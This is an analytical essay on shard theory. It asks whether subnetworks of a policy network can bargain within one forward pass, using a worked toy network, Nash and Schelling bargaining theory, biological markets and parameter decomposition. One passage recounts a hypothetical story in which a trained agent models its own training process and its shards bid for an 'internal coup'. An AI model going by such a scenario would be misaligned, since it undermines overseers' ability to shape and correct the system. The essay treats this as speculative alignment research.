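# Whether parts of a neural network can bargain within one forward pass

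## The claim that parts of a network negotiate

Shard theory is a research program in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner began it in 2022 to explain how the rewards an agent gets while it learns produce the values it ends up with, in people as well as in artificial neural networks. On their account, a trained agent has many learned pieces, called shards, rather than a single goal. A shard grows by being active when reward arrives, and it influences decisions mainly in situations that resemble those in which it grew. Several writers in the program have gone further and described shards as negotiating with each other, by making bids, scheming and coming to terms. Taken literally, this description means that parts of a single network bargain with each other.

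Pope and Turner's main example, in the post that set out the theory for humans, is a baby who likes juice. The baby first tastes juice by luck. The sugar activates innate reward circuitry, and the brain strengthens whatever computations were running just before, including one that makes the baby grab a pouch it can see. That reflex is the beginning of a juice shard. Later, when the baby has a rough model of the room, it happens to turn around, sees a pouch, and grabs it by the same reflex. The reward now strengthens turning around as well, at least when the baby's model places juice behind it, and after enough repetitions the baby can plan a little.

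Plans can then conflict. If there is juice on one side and a friendly adult on the other, a baby that keeps turning between them gets neither. Learning penalizes this dithering, so the active shards have to produce one coherent plan. Pope and Turner found it useful to view this as a kind of "bidding". When the juice shard activates, it fires in whatever way used to make juice-getting plans more likely to go ahead, and they call this a bid for plans with juice in them. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice of the post from the research center where Turner was a postdoc, gives an adult example of how reward shapes thinking. When a friend's smile triggers reward, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell a joke.

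### One pass through a small network

Whether anything in the baby's case counts as bargaining depends on what happens inside a network while it computes. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A network that chooses actions is a policy, which is a rule that turns an input into an action or into probabilities over actions.

A toy policy for the baby has two inputs, one for juice and one for the adult. Each is 1 if the thing is in view and 0 if it is not. The policy can reach for the juice, turn to the adult, or stay still. It keeps a running list of four numbers. When both juice and adult are in view, the list starts as (1, 1, 0, 0), the two inputs followed by two blanks.

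The calculation goes through layers, which run in a fixed order. Layer one has two units. The juice unit multiplies the first number by a weight of 2 and adds the result to the third number. The adult unit multiplies the second number by a weight of 1.5 and adds the result to the fourth. The list is now (1, 1, 2, 1.5). Layer two has one unit, which subtracts the difference between the third and fourth numbers from the fourth if the third is larger. That leaves (1, 1, 2, 1).

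The last two numbers are the network's raw scores for reaching and for turning, and staying still has a constant score of 0. Raw scores of this kind are logits. To get probabilities from them, one raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p(\text{reach}) = \frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{1}+e^{0}} = \frac{7.39}{11.11} \approx 0.67$$

Turning comes out at about 0.24 and staying still at 0.09. A random draw with these probabilities then fixes the action.

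Everything from the first list to the three probabilities is one forward pass. The list is a miniature residual stream. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the residual stream is a running sum of vectors, often thousands of numbers long, that every layer reads from and adds to. The layers run in order, so the unit in layer two can respond to what the juice unit added, but the juice unit has finished by then and cannot respond back. A language model writes a long answer by running many passes, roughly one for each word or piece of a word.

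The juice unit and its weight form a subnetwork, a subset of the weights or units that performs an identifiable function. One way to identify the function is to remove the subnetwork. If the weight of 2 becomes 0, the logits become 0 for reaching, 1.5 for turning and 0 for staying still. The probability of reaching falls from 0.67 to 0.15, and the probability of turning rises to 0.69. If there is no juice in view, removing the juice unit changes nothing, because it was adding nothing to the logits. So the toy already has a part whose influence on the decision depends on context.

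To count as a shard, the part must also owe its strength to past reinforcement. Suppose the draw comes out as "reach", the baby gets its juice, and the reward is 1. A standard rule in reinforcement learning, the policy gradient, then changes each weight $w$ by

$$\Delta w = \eta \, R \, \frac{\partial \log p(\text{action taken})}{\partial w}$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the speed of learning. In the toy, a slight increase in the juice weight raises the logit for reaching and, by way of layer two, lowers the logit for turning by the same amount. The derivative is therefore (1 − 0.67) + 0.24, or about 0.58. With $\eta$ at 0.5 the weight goes from 2 to 2.29, and from this change alone the probability of reaching on the next such occasion is about 0.76. (The rule would adjust the adult unit's weight too.) With a reward of 0 nothing would have changed.

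All of this happens after the pass. During the pass, the activations (the four numbers in the list) change, but the weights do not. Pope made the same distinction when discussing introspection on AXRP (2023), a podcast about alignment research. He said that a person introspecting at a given moment is looking at activations, which are the product of learning, whereas training operates on the weights. A reward can therefore make a subnetwork stronger in later passes, but it cannot serve as compensation or a reply within the pass that led to it.

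### Influence, bids and negotiation

Leon Lang (2023), in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, advised readers to judge the theory's related claims separately, since a question like "do I agree with shard theory?" has no good answer. This advice is especially useful for talk of bargaining, because shard theorists make at least three claims about how shards affect what an agent does, and these differ greatly in what they require of a network.

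The most modest claim is that shards influence decisions. In the toy model, they do so through two multiplications. Shards seem to influence decisions in real networks as well. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* that the network they studied pursues several goals depending on context. This kind of influence doesn't require a planner, or that one part of the network represent the existence of another.

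Bidding adds a planner, a process that considers possible courses of action and settles on one. A shard then affects the action only by influencing the planner. Suppose that remembering drinking juice at the right moment has tended to tip the baby's planner toward juice. Reinforcement will then have shaped the juice shard to bring up such memories at opportune times. The shard does not plan. It repeats what worked, so a trick that has never occurred before is no more likely to occur now than any other random event. Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), a hypothetical story about an AI trained to value diamonds, describes a more capable version. The planner holds a rough plan, such as staying in the room, and the world model predicts its consequences. The diamond shard then changes the plan in whatever way is predicted to yield more diamonds, and the cycle repeats.

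Something close to literal bidding exists in the lamprey, a jawless fish. Separate regions of its pallium, the structure that evolved into the cerebral cortex in other animals, each handle one behavior, such as fleeing a predator or tracking prey. Each region sends a signal to the striatum, a part deeper in the brain, and the signal's strength depends on the animal's surroundings and internal state. The circuitry there suppresses every behavior by default and releases the one with the strongest signal. This competition is useful because a fish cannot flee and build a nest at the same time. But the result takes effect without any region having to accept it, and no region needs information about how the others would respond to a weaker or stronger signal.

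Negotiation is a much larger claim, and it appears in the overview that first introduced the program, David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022). Udell describes small shards as rather stupid, since each is a trigger that releases a fixed routine. Large shards chain many small ones together. They have richer models of the world, respond to a wider range of situations and can, he thinks, get quite smart. All the shards share one brain, and each can affect things only through its connections to other shards, the body's movements, and the loop of self-supervised learning, in which the brain trains itself by predicting its own inputs. Because the interests of the large shards partly clash and partly coincide, Udell proposes using game theory to model them as players in a negotiation.

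Udell gives the example of someone who turns down their best law school offer because they fear the school would feed an egotistical streak they dislike in themselves, even though the eventual salary would serve most of their goals. This would be strange if a person had one fixed utility function. Udell attributes it to the person's other shards, which use their joint control over behavior, while they still have a veto, to keep the egotistical shard away from rewards that would strengthen it. He gives the same explanation for why many people who know how rewarding heroin is avoid it. He sees poorer negotiation in a drinker who avoids the bar and then binges, where a coalition of shards keeps the alcoholic shard away from its cues until a cue gets through.

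Moral philosophy has a place in the scheme too. Shards that negotiate well might look for a common rule that gives each of them what it is after in the situations it covers, and they would have no stake in what the rule implies anywhere else. This, Udell thinks, looks a lot like the philosopher's habit of testing a moral theory against one intuition after another. If the negotiation were perfect, the whole collection would behave much like a single agent that maximizes a blend of its shards' values. (Turner's diamond story ends in a similar place, with what he calls a "values handshake" among the shards.)

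Udell's plan depends on shards literally negotiating. He does not expect training to give an AI exactly the values its designers want, but he hopes it can give the AI some shards of human value among many alien ones. He expects these shards to bargain for what people care about as the system gets smarter. Even a small share of a very large future would be worth a lot. To secure one, the shards must be able to refuse to agree until they get a share. If the network merely happens to produce compromises under training conditions, the human-value shards might get nothing once conditions change.

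On the Alignment Forum's reference page on shard theory, Udell, the pseudonymous Noosphere89 and others write that some shards in large networks get intelligent enough to be "well-modeled as playing negotiation games" among themselves. Pope and Turner were more guarded. In their post, they denied that shards are full subagents and estimated that most are optimizers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is one. The theory's proponents do not expect even advanced shards to have private world models.

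The two positions are technically compatible, because Pope and Turner were writing about most shards and the forum page is about the sophisticated few. "Well-modeled as" is also a hedge, since a description can predict behavior without matching the mechanism behind it. Economists, for example, model a firm as a single maximizer although they know it is made up of many people. But a thermostat cannot negotiate, so anyone who accepts both positions needs to explain how a shard that works like a thermostat becomes one that can negotiate.

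### The gap between reflexes and negotiators

Much of the criticism of shard theory concerns that part of the theory, and some of it is about missing detail. At the end of 2022, Lawrence Chan summarized the theory in nine theses, which a later forum discussion, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, reproduces. One is that active shards bid for plans in a way that reinforcement learning has shaped. The thesis doesn't specify what form a bid takes, how the planner works, how much weight each shard has, or how the bids combine into an action. The theory at that time also lacked a definition precise enough to identify the shards in a given network.

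The missing rule for combining bids matters because the same bids can have different results under different rules. Suppose the baby has three plans: go to the juice, go to the adult, or compromise by carrying the juice to the adult. The juice shard supports these with strengths 3, 0 and 2, and the adult shard with 0, 3 and 2. If the planner adds the bids, the totals are 3, 3 and 4, and the compromise wins. If it takes the strongest single bid, as the lamprey does, the compromise loses. If each shard can block any plan to which it gives less than 1, only the compromise is left. Adding and blocking lead to the same behavior, but only blocking lets a shard refuse a plan, so an observer who sees the baby carry the juice to the adult learns very little about whether the shards had to agree.

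A harsher complaint is that the word "shard" adds little to what skeptical machine-learning researchers already assumed, that a network is a set of heuristics. On this view, the interesting point is that simple rules combine into larger and larger parts, with behavior that is more goal-directed at each level, an idea at least as old as Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind*. Shard theorists, according to these critics, were so intent on rebutting the notion of a perfectly rational maximizer that they overlooked how rational agents arise from heuristics at all.

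A related criticism is more sympathetic to shard theory but more damaging to the claim about negotiation. The theory starts with rules such as "if a diamond is nearby, go to it" and ends with parts that have their own beliefs and desires and negotiate with one another, but it explains very little about how the rules develop into such parts. Alignment researchers already had a similar problem, since they expected AI systems to start as crude bundles of heuristics and become formidable rational agents, but could not say much about the stages in between. Shard theory moves this problem inside the system, where it arises separately for every large shard.

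Shard theorists have replied that the gap in their account is smaller than this objection suggests, though still substantial. The example of a baby progressing from grabbing to turning around to planning is meant to fill part of it. They also reject the comparison with a set of heuristics, because skeptics usually mean a collection of shallow statistical associations, while shard theorists mean rules that chain and interlock to build up intelligence. How values would negotiate remained an open research problem for them, and their pseudocode for shard-based planning was still in development.

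Turner's diamond story is probably the fullest published attempt to explain how crude early rules could develop into strategic shards. In the story, these rules begin to feed into one another. In one illustration, a nearby person's mood sets off a shallow search for ways to please them, which stops after fifteen timesteps and stores its results in the agent's recurrent state, a memory that lasts from one step to the next. This is much more specific than "the shards get smarter", but the computation needs many steps and somewhere to store its results. Later, the shards are strategic enough that some might bid for a sudden change in the balance of power among them, which Turner calls an "internal coup". By then the agent is modeling its own training process. There is still little explanation of how a rule that searches for ways to please people becomes a participant in a coup.

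Other skeptics doubt that shards ever engage in sophisticated game theory. A network might instead develop one shard that reasons about consequences and runs everything, or its shards might merge. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* leans toward this view. One contributor considers the theory a fairly good description of how current language models make decisions, and a better account of animals than of adult humans, but expects more intelligent systems to become more coherent and perhaps end up as maximizers of whichever goals won the competition. Another had long objected that a more agentic shard would eventually seize control, then noticed that Chan lists this among the theory's own theses. If they are right, shards could negotiate only for a short period, because they are too simple before it and only one may remain afterward.

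Little of this literature is about a single forward pass. The law school applicant has weeks to think, the drinker's coalition holds for a while before it fails, and the diamond agent has a memory and a long training run ahead of it. In all these cases the network runs many times, and in several its weights also change. Yet the literature describes the network in general in terms of bids and deals, as though shards negotiate whenever they are active together. That would include every pass in which two shards influence the same decision.

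The question is whether any two subnetworks of a trained policy can bargain during one forward pass. The weights are fixed, the policy gets one input, and any bargaining must happen before the policy outputs its probabilities. Does each subnetwork have its own ranking of the outcomes and some control over which one occurs? Is there an outcome that occurs only if both accept it, and a different one that occurs if they do not? Does either represent how the other would respond to different offers, and does that representation affect what is offered? Can an offer reach the other subnetwork and a reply come back before the pass ends? Can either give up an option in a way the other can detect? Where the answer is no, would it still be no if the network could run again?

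## What bargaining requires

Those questions come from bargaining theory, which began with the two-person case. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who can both gain by cooperating and have more than one way to do so. Neither can affect how well off the other is without the other's consent. An employer and a union are roughly in this position, as are two countries negotiating over trade. Nash wanted to work out how much each side should expect to get.

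### The bargaining problem

A two-person bargaining problem consists of a feasible set and a disagreement point. The feasible set contains every combination of payoffs that the two people could reach by agreeing. The disagreement point is what each of them gets if they reach no agreement. Narahari's university lecture notes, *The Two Person Bargaining Problem* (2012), give three conditions for a bargaining situation: some agreement must benefit both people, they must have conflicting interests about which one to make, and nobody may impose an agreement on anyone who doesn't approve it.

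Suppose a venue will pay two musicians, Ana and Ben, 100 units for a joint concert if they can agree how to split the money. If they can't, each will play alone elsewhere that evening, Ana for 30 and Ben for 10. The disagreement point is then (30, 10). Any split that gives Ana more than 30 and less than 90 is better for both than no deal, but Ana wants her share to be near the top of that range and Ben wants it near the bottom.

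Nash's solution is the split that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible, where a gain is whatever a person gets beyond their disagreement payoff. If Ana gets $x$, the product is

$$(x-30)(100-x-10) = (x-30)(90-x)$$

The product is largest when $x$ is 60. Ana gets 60 and Ben gets 40, so each gains 30 and the product is 900. An even split would give them gains of 20 and 40, with a product of 800.

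Ana gets the larger share because she has a better alternative, even though she never uses it. If her solo fee rose to 50, the solution would give her 70, and Ben would get 10 less. If the two solo fees came to more than 100, Ana and Ben would have nothing to bargain over.

Nash derived the product from a few assumptions. The two people won't settle on an outcome if another would be better for both. If their positions are symmetrical, they gain equally. Removing options they wouldn't have chosen doesn't change their choice. The scale on which he measured each person's preferences also has no fixed unit, so counting Ana's money in cents can't change the deal.

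The proof begins with units chosen so that the outcome with the largest product of gains gives each person a gain of 1. No feasible outcome can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between it and (1, 1) would have a product above 1, which is the maximum. The whole feasible set therefore fits inside a larger symmetric set, where (1, 1) is the only outcome that treats both people equally and that they cannot both improve on. They would choose (1, 1) from the larger set, and removing the extra options doesn't change their choice.

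The solution does not always maximize the total gain. In an example from the same paper, Bill and Jack have no money and swap belongings. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. Bill values the ball at 2 and Jack values it at 1, so if Bill kept it, the total gain would rise from 17 to 18. But the gains would then be 14 and 4, and their product would fall to 56.

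The axioms determine which agreement the parties reach but don't describe how they reach it. An arbitrator who knew the two solo fees could arrive at 60 and 40 without asking Ana or Ben anything. Narahari assumes that, for negotiators and impartial arbitrators alike, the result should depend only on the disagreement payoffs and on what is feasible.

Nash treated the bargaining process separately in a second paper of the same year, *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, which derives a solution in two ways. One again uses axioms. The other models the steps of the negotiation as a game in which each player acts alone. Later economists built other models of the process, including ones in which the players take turns making offers. The journal version of Nash's paper also states that "cooperative" assumes the two people can discuss their situation and agree on a joint plan, and that the agreement is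 enforceable. Both are large assumptions to make about parts of a neural network.

### What each side expects the other to accept

Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on conflict and deterrence, began with the process of bargaining. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) set aside the part of bargaining in which the two sides look for changes that help everybody, as when an insurer saves money and pleases a client by paying cash instead of repairing the client's car. He focused on the part where more for one side means less for the other, as when two trucks loaded with dynamite meet on a road wide enough for one, and one of them has to back up.

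In such cases, each party is guided mainly by what it expects the other to accept. Suppose Ana and Ben are about to settle on 60 and 40. Ana would have taken 55 rather than lose the concert, and Ben knows this. Ben would have taken 35, and Ana knows that too. Each would also accept less than they get from any other split within the range, so the money alone gives neither of them a reason to stop at a particular split. The bargaining ends when one of them concedes enough. Ana concedes if she thinks Ben won't, and Ben holds out if he thinks she will concede. Her best choice depends on what she believes about him, including what she thinks he believes about her.

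A threat or an offer works by changing what the other side expects, so it has no effect on a party without expectations. This is also why strength and intelligence don't always help in bargaining. In one of Schelling's examples, a man at the door threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10, and he is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. A threat of mutual destruction can't deter someone who is unable to understand it.

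Finding a plan that is better for two shards, the part of bargaining that this account leaves out, does not require either shard to expect anything of the other. A planner can find such a plan by searching through many, much as the insurer finds a cheaper way to please its client.

### Five conditions and what remains without them

Between them, these accounts imply five conditions for bargaining in the full sense:

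- There are separate parties. Each ranks the outcomes in a way of its own and has some control over which one comes about.
- The outcome depends on agreement. Some outcome comes about only if the parties accept it, and another comes about if they do not.
- At least one party has a model of the other, which is an internal state that represents how the other would respond to different offers and that affects what is offered.
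- There is a channel through which an offer can reach the other party and a reply can come back.
- The parties can commit themselves, which means giving up options in a way that the other party can detect.

One way to check that each condition is needed is to remove it from the case of Ana and Ben while changing as little else as possible.

Bargaining requires separate parties, each with preferences and some control over the outcome. If Ben doesn't care what he earns and plays the concert whenever Ana tells him to, Ana decides the split alone and Ben carries out her decision. The same thing happens if Ben cares a great deal but has a contract that obliges him to play for whatever Ana pays.

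If the outcome doesn't depend on agreement, the process is something like a vote. The venue might insist that the concert go ahead, ask each musician to propose a split, and pay them the average of the two. If Ana proposes 80 for herself and Ben proposes that she get 30, she gets 55. Both have influenced the result, but neither can refuse it. The solo fees also no longer matter. Even if Ben had an offer of 40 elsewhere, Ana would still get 55, because he couldn't take the other job.

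A numerical example shows why the third condition matters. Suppose each musician must name a fee once, knowing nothing about what the other would accept, and each picks a random number between their own solo fee and 100. Their demands fit within the 100 units only about 29 percent of the time, and Ana's average gain is under 6, compared with 30 under the product rule. If they could keep naming fees, they would eventually find a pair that fits, but luck would still decide the terms.

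Only one side needs a model of the other. Suppose Ben automatically accepts anything above 10 and never thinks about Ana. If Ana knows this, she offers him 11 and keeps 89. The negotiation is very one-sided, but Ana still has to fit her offer to what Ben would refuse, and she would still lose the concert if he refused. If a shard works like a thermostat, it could only play Ben's role in a bargain.

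Without a channel, neither Ana nor Ben can learn what the other wants, so the obvious choice for each is to take the solo job.

The fifth condition matters when an agreement takes time to carry out. Suppose the venue leaves the 100 units on a table in cash. Ana and Ben agree on 60 and 40, but neither can give up the option of grabbing more, so the money goes to whoever is quicker or stronger. *Mating First, Mating More*, a 2009 study of wild lemurs, draws a similar distinction between power that comes from force and leverage, which an animal has when others need something it possesses and must trade for it because they cannot take it. If the venue pays each musician directly once both have signed, rather than leaving out cash, the problem disappears because neither has anything left to go back on.

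### Bargaining without offers

The list may be too strict, since people often reach terms without speaking. Schelling counted this as tacit bargaining, in which adversaries watch and interpret each other's behavior, and each knows that the other is doing so. One of his examples is taking the right of way from a taxi. No one makes an explicit offer, but a driver who edges forward is still communicating.

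Tacit bargaining makes the other conditions harder to meet. Suppose the venue asks Ana and Ben to write down their fees separately and will pay them only if the total is no more than 100. They know each other's solo fees but can't talk. Ana may think 60 and 40 is the natural split because her alternative is better, while Ben may think an even split is. She then writes 60, he writes 50, and they lose the concert. Because they can't discover the mismatch by talking, each has to predict what the other will regard as natural and what the other expects in return.

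*Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) describes a game that shows how much can depend on such expectations. Two people can each claim an asset worth 99. If only one claims it, that person gets it. If both do, they fight and each loses 1. Without a shared understanding of who should have it, the symmetrical solution is for each to claim it with a probability of 99 percent. They then fight about 98 percent of the time, and on average neither gains anything. If both understand that the asset belongs to the first person, she claims it and he doesn't, so there is no fight. The payoffs for each combination of choices are the same in both cases. An outcome that shared expectations single out in this way is usually called a focal point.

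Virtual bargaining doesn't require people to exchange messages or even watch each other. According to *Virtual bargaining* (Misyak and Chater, 2014), people who need to coordinate choose what they would agree to if they could talk it over. Each may run through the negotiation mentally or simply see how it would end.

The theory first keeps only the feasible agreements, those in which neither player can gain at the other's expense by breaking the deal. It then ranks these by the product of the two players' gains, as Nash did. Ranking by product can favor a different outcome than ranking by sum. If two players can coordinate on payoffs of either (10, 1) or (5, 5), the first has the larger sum, 11 against 10, but the second has the larger product, 25 against 10. Misyak and Chater predict that players will choose (5, 5), since both can see that the second player would never agree to a payoff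 of 1.

The idea was tested with a new game, a prisoner's dilemma with an extra option. If both players cooperate, each gets 30. If both defect, each gets 20. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 40. The extra option is to cooperate and set a booby trap, which lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and leaves a defecting opponent with −100. Standard game theory predicts mutual defection. Whatever the opponent does, cooperating without the trap is slightly better than cooperating with it, so both players rule out the trap. That leaves an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, in which both defect.

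If the two could talk, however, they would quickly see that both setting traps gives each of them 29. The deal is also safe. A player who skips the trap saves 1 unit and does the other no harm, and a player who defects is badly hurt. They could do better still by setting the trap only some of the time. If the opponent cooperates without a trap with probability $p$ and sets one otherwise, defecting pays less than cooperating when

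$$40p - 100(1-p) < 30$$

This holds when $p$ is below 13/14, so it is enough for a trap to occur slightly more than one time in fourteen. In the first experiment with the game, people's choices fitted virtual bargaining well and did not fit the standard prediction.

Power also affects these imagined negotiations. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* describes a gangster and his frightened sidekick. When the gangster hands over a stolen watch, the sidekick assumes he is only being shown it and gives it back. When the sidekick hands it over, the gangster keeps it. If the gangster is rich and the sidekick poor, the pair's total satisfaction might well be greater if the sidekick had the watch, but both know the gangster would win an argument about it.

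When people predict each other this well, very small signals can carry a lot. *Representational change is integral to reasoning* describes a game with three boxes, some holding bananas and others scorpions. One player knows what is in every box and can mark only one of them. The other knows how many boxes of each kind there are, sees the mark, and tries to open as many banana boxes as possible. If there is only one banana box, marking it tells the second player everything. If there are two, marking the scorpion box would do the same, but only if the second player realizes that the mark has changed its meaning. (The players want the same thing, so this is coordination rather than bargaining.)

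Some philosophers doubt that virtual bargaining is really bargaining. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* asks why an agreement two people would have made gives either of them a reason to act on it. Actual bargains and contracts may give reasons, but in virtual bargaining nobody has made one. The paper quotes the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who wrote that the imaginary contract on which some theories base political obligation is "no contract at all".

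This is an objection to virtual bargaining as an account of what it is rational to do, but it doesn't count against the experiment, which was about what people do. It also doesn't show that the players in the booby-trap game lack anything on the list except a channel and a way to commit themselves. The two players have conflicting temptations, each needs the other's cooperation to get 29, and each chooses by working out what the other would accept. This is a thin kind of bargaining that needs an unusually good model of the other side.

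### Trade between organisms

Some cases in biology seem to need no model. The Hawaiian bobtail squid feeds luminous bacteria in an organ on its underside, and their light hides its silhouette from anything below. *Biological trade and markets* (Hammerstein and Noë, 2016) describes this as trade. A young squid picks up its bacteria from the sea soon after hatching. It has antibacterial defenses at the entrances to the organ, which luminous bacteria seem better able to resist than other kinds. Every day the squid expels 90 to 95 percent of the bacteria, and it somehow gets rid of those that stay dark. A bacterium that stopped glowing would therefore lose its food and its place in the organ.

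Human trade relies on contracts and courts, which other organisms lack. Hammerstein and Noë therefore argue that trade between other organisms survives only if it is self-stabilizing, meaning that no trader would do better by cheating. They also think that the branch of game theory to which the 1950 solution belongs has little relevance to biology, since it assumes the cooperation that biologists are trying to explain. In nature, traders often refrain from cheating because their partners could choose someone else. *Game theory in biology* describes a biological market as one in which several traders of one kind make offers and traders of another kind choose among them.

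Such markets can reproduce the effect of Ana's solo fee. Among paper wasps, subordinate females help to feed the group they have joined. A 2017 study, *Market forces influence helping behaviour in cooperatively breeding paper wasps*, first tested whether subordinates had anywhere else to go. The researchers removed established nests and all their residents, then released a single wasp from each. At least 24 of 32 recent joiners and 17 of 34 low-ranking subordinates joined other nests or started new ones with other wasps. When the researchers increased the number of outside options, subordinates foraged less for their groups, so better alternatives got them better terms, as market theory predicts.

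A wasp could follow a rule to forage less when there are many nests nearby, without representing what the other wasps would accept. There is even less reason to think that bacteria represent what their partners would accept. Natural selection can adjust the terms of trade over many generations, as training can adjust a network's weights between passes, and the organisms then only have to act on the result. So an outcome that responds to each side's alternatives is some evidence of bargaining, but other processes can produce the same response.

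### Which conditions are necessary

Bargaining of any kind requires separate parties and an outcome that depends on their agreement. Both conditions are part of Nash's 1950 bargaining problem, and both still hold in every case that relaxes its other assumptions. Even the squid and its bacteria have separate interests, and their exchange continues only as long as each side provides something.

Whether bargaining requires a model of the other party is more contentious. Nash assumed that each person fully knows the other's preferences, which is far more than most negotiators know. Schelling made expectations about the other side the core of the subject. Hammerstein and Noë explain a great deal of trade without any such knowledge, and anyone who uses "bargaining" for every exchange whose terms depend on both sides will want to include their cases. A narrower use, in which both tacit and explicit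 bargaining require some model of the other party but exchange does not, is better for the question about networks. Udell's claim that large shards negotiate is about what happens inside the system while it decides, so a shard that trades without such a model, as a luminous bacterium does, would not support it.

Only explicit bargaining requires a channel for offers and replies. Tacit bargainers rely on observed behavior, and virtual bargainers rely on what they already know about each other. That knowledge has to come from somewhere, so strangers with nothing in common and no way to communicate would be left with the lottery.

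The economists differ most over commitment. In Schelling's essay, a party's ability to bind itself visibly often settles the terms. Theories that assume enforceable agreements cannot address how parties bind themselves, and Myerson credits Schelling with getting later game theorists to study this. Myerson also suggests that settling on shared expectations may be the only sense in which players can truly cooperate. On that view, a deal holds because neither side would gain by departing from it alone. The booby-trap game and the squid support a similar view. Commitment is therefore necessary when someone could profit by backing out of a deal later, as is often the case with explicit deals, but not when the deal enforces itself or takes effect at once.

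### Bargainers and things that resemble them

The conditions for bargaining concern how an outcome comes about, so the outcome alone can't show whether they hold. Misyak and Chater mention flocks of birds, which can move as a coherent whole because each bird follows simple rules for adjusting its flight to its neighbors. These rules contain no goal, even though the flock may look as though it has one.

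People can also act as though they had bargained without doing so. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of research on how people make moral judgments, notes that someone can simulate a discussion with the other party, work out the result of such a discussion and act on it directly, or behave *as if* a negotiation had been possible without consciously thinking of one. All three might lead to the same choice. The arbitrator who gives Ana 60 and Ben 40 is a clearer case, because the result matches the 1950 solution though no one has bargained. Adding up logits in a network can also resemble bargaining, since adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers.

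The difference between bargaining and a good imitation of it matters when circumstances change, because bargainers can fail in a way that a calculation cannot. Suppose Ben's solo fee rises from 10 to 45 and Ana doesn't hear about it. She offers him 40, he refuses, and there is no time for another offer. They lose the concert, although 100 units would have been enough to make both better off. This happens because Ana's estimate of the least Ben will accept can differ from the actual amount, whereas the arbitrator's calculation uses a single figure for both.

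In principle, we can apply the same test to a network. If one subnetwork bargains with another, the activations should contain an estimate of what the second would accept, separate from whatever makes the second accept or resist. Changing only that estimate should change what the first offers.

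## Whether a subnetwork can be a party

One part of a network can estimate what another would accept only if the network has two such parts. Like any party, a part of a network needs a ranking and control. It also needs a boundary that determines which weights belong to it. The ranking must be the part's own, not just the one that the whole network's behavior shows.

The juice unit in the toy network has some control, since removing it cuts the probability of reaching from 0.67 to 0.15. Its boundary also looks clear, but only because the toy has one unit for each input. The unit in layer two could belong to either side or to neither. When the juice signal is larger, it lowers the score for turning, which favors the juice, but it also doubles the effect of any increase in the adult signal. It is also not obvious that a unit that multiplies a number by 2 ranks anything.

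### Where one part ends

The most obvious candidates for the parts of a real network are its units, its layers and, in a transformer, its attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) points out that none of these reliably matches a single computation. Units often serve several unrelated functions, and a single function often spans many units or heads. Layers are even worse candidates, because nearly everything the network computes passes through each of them.

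If two supposed parties share most of their weights, it is hard to say that there are two of them. *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory* treats whether shards are separate as an empirical question on which the theory depends. It interprets the theory as claiming that training builds shards as loosely coupled subnetworks, which compete through the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. The alternative is "one big circuit", in which every reward slightly adjusts the whole network and dividing it into shards would mean little.

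The evidence in that post is mixed. In InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, dog detectors depend on fur detectors, which depend on curve detectors, so the higher parts share many of their lower parts. In transformers, researchers have isolated more independent circuits, such as one that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. A network could also be divided by stage instead of by goal. It might first select an abstract action, such as eating the lollipop, and then translate that into movements. Every goal would then involve both stages.

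### Splitting the weights into pieces

Parameter decomposition is a way to find the parts of a network without assuming that they are units, heads or layers. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version. It defined a network's mechanisms as the pieces of its weights that allow the shortest description of what the network does on each input. Braun and colleagues later developed a version called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, and applied it to a small language model.

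VPD begins by writing each matrix of weights as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents. Each has rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single row. Layer one of the toy network shows why there is a choice to make. Its weights form a matrix that takes the two inputs, juice and adult, to the third and fourth numbers on the list, and this matrix is the sum of two rank-one pieces in more than one way:

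$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.75\\1&0.75\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.75\\-1&0.75\end{pmatrix}$$

Both sums are correct, but if only juice is in view, the first split needs one of its pieces and the second needs both. VPD searches for a split in which each input needs as few pieces as possible, so it favors the first.

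To find out which pieces an input needs, VPD trains a second network alongside the pieces. For each input, this network predicts how far each piece can be turned down without changing the output. VPD tests these predictions by turning down the supposedly unneeded pieces by various amounts and in various combinations, some chosen at random and others found by an adversarial search for those that change the output most. If the output changes, training corrects the pieces and the predictions. Another penalty discourages pieces that a large share of inputs need, and a small leftover piece makes up any difference between the sum of the other pieces and the original weights.

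Testing many combinations matters because two pieces can cancel each other out. If one adds 5 to a number and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so a test that removed all the unneeded pieces at once might class both as unneeded. Removing either one alone would reveal that the network was using them. In a forum announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team wrote that this kind of test had been important for finding the right pieces and casts some doubt on subnetworks that other methods have identified.

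The language model had 67 million parameters and four layers. VPD split its 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which only about 10,000 did anything. At each position in a text, the model needed an average of 205, or about 2 percent of the active ones. Many had recognizable roles. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes one that responds to the eyes of emoticons. When the team edited it to promote the letter "o", the model predicted a shocked face after every pair of eyes. The summary also traces how the model chooses "her" in "the princess lost her crown". One pathway passes on the information that "princess" refers to a female person. Another detects "lost" and raises the scores of object pronouns, including "her".

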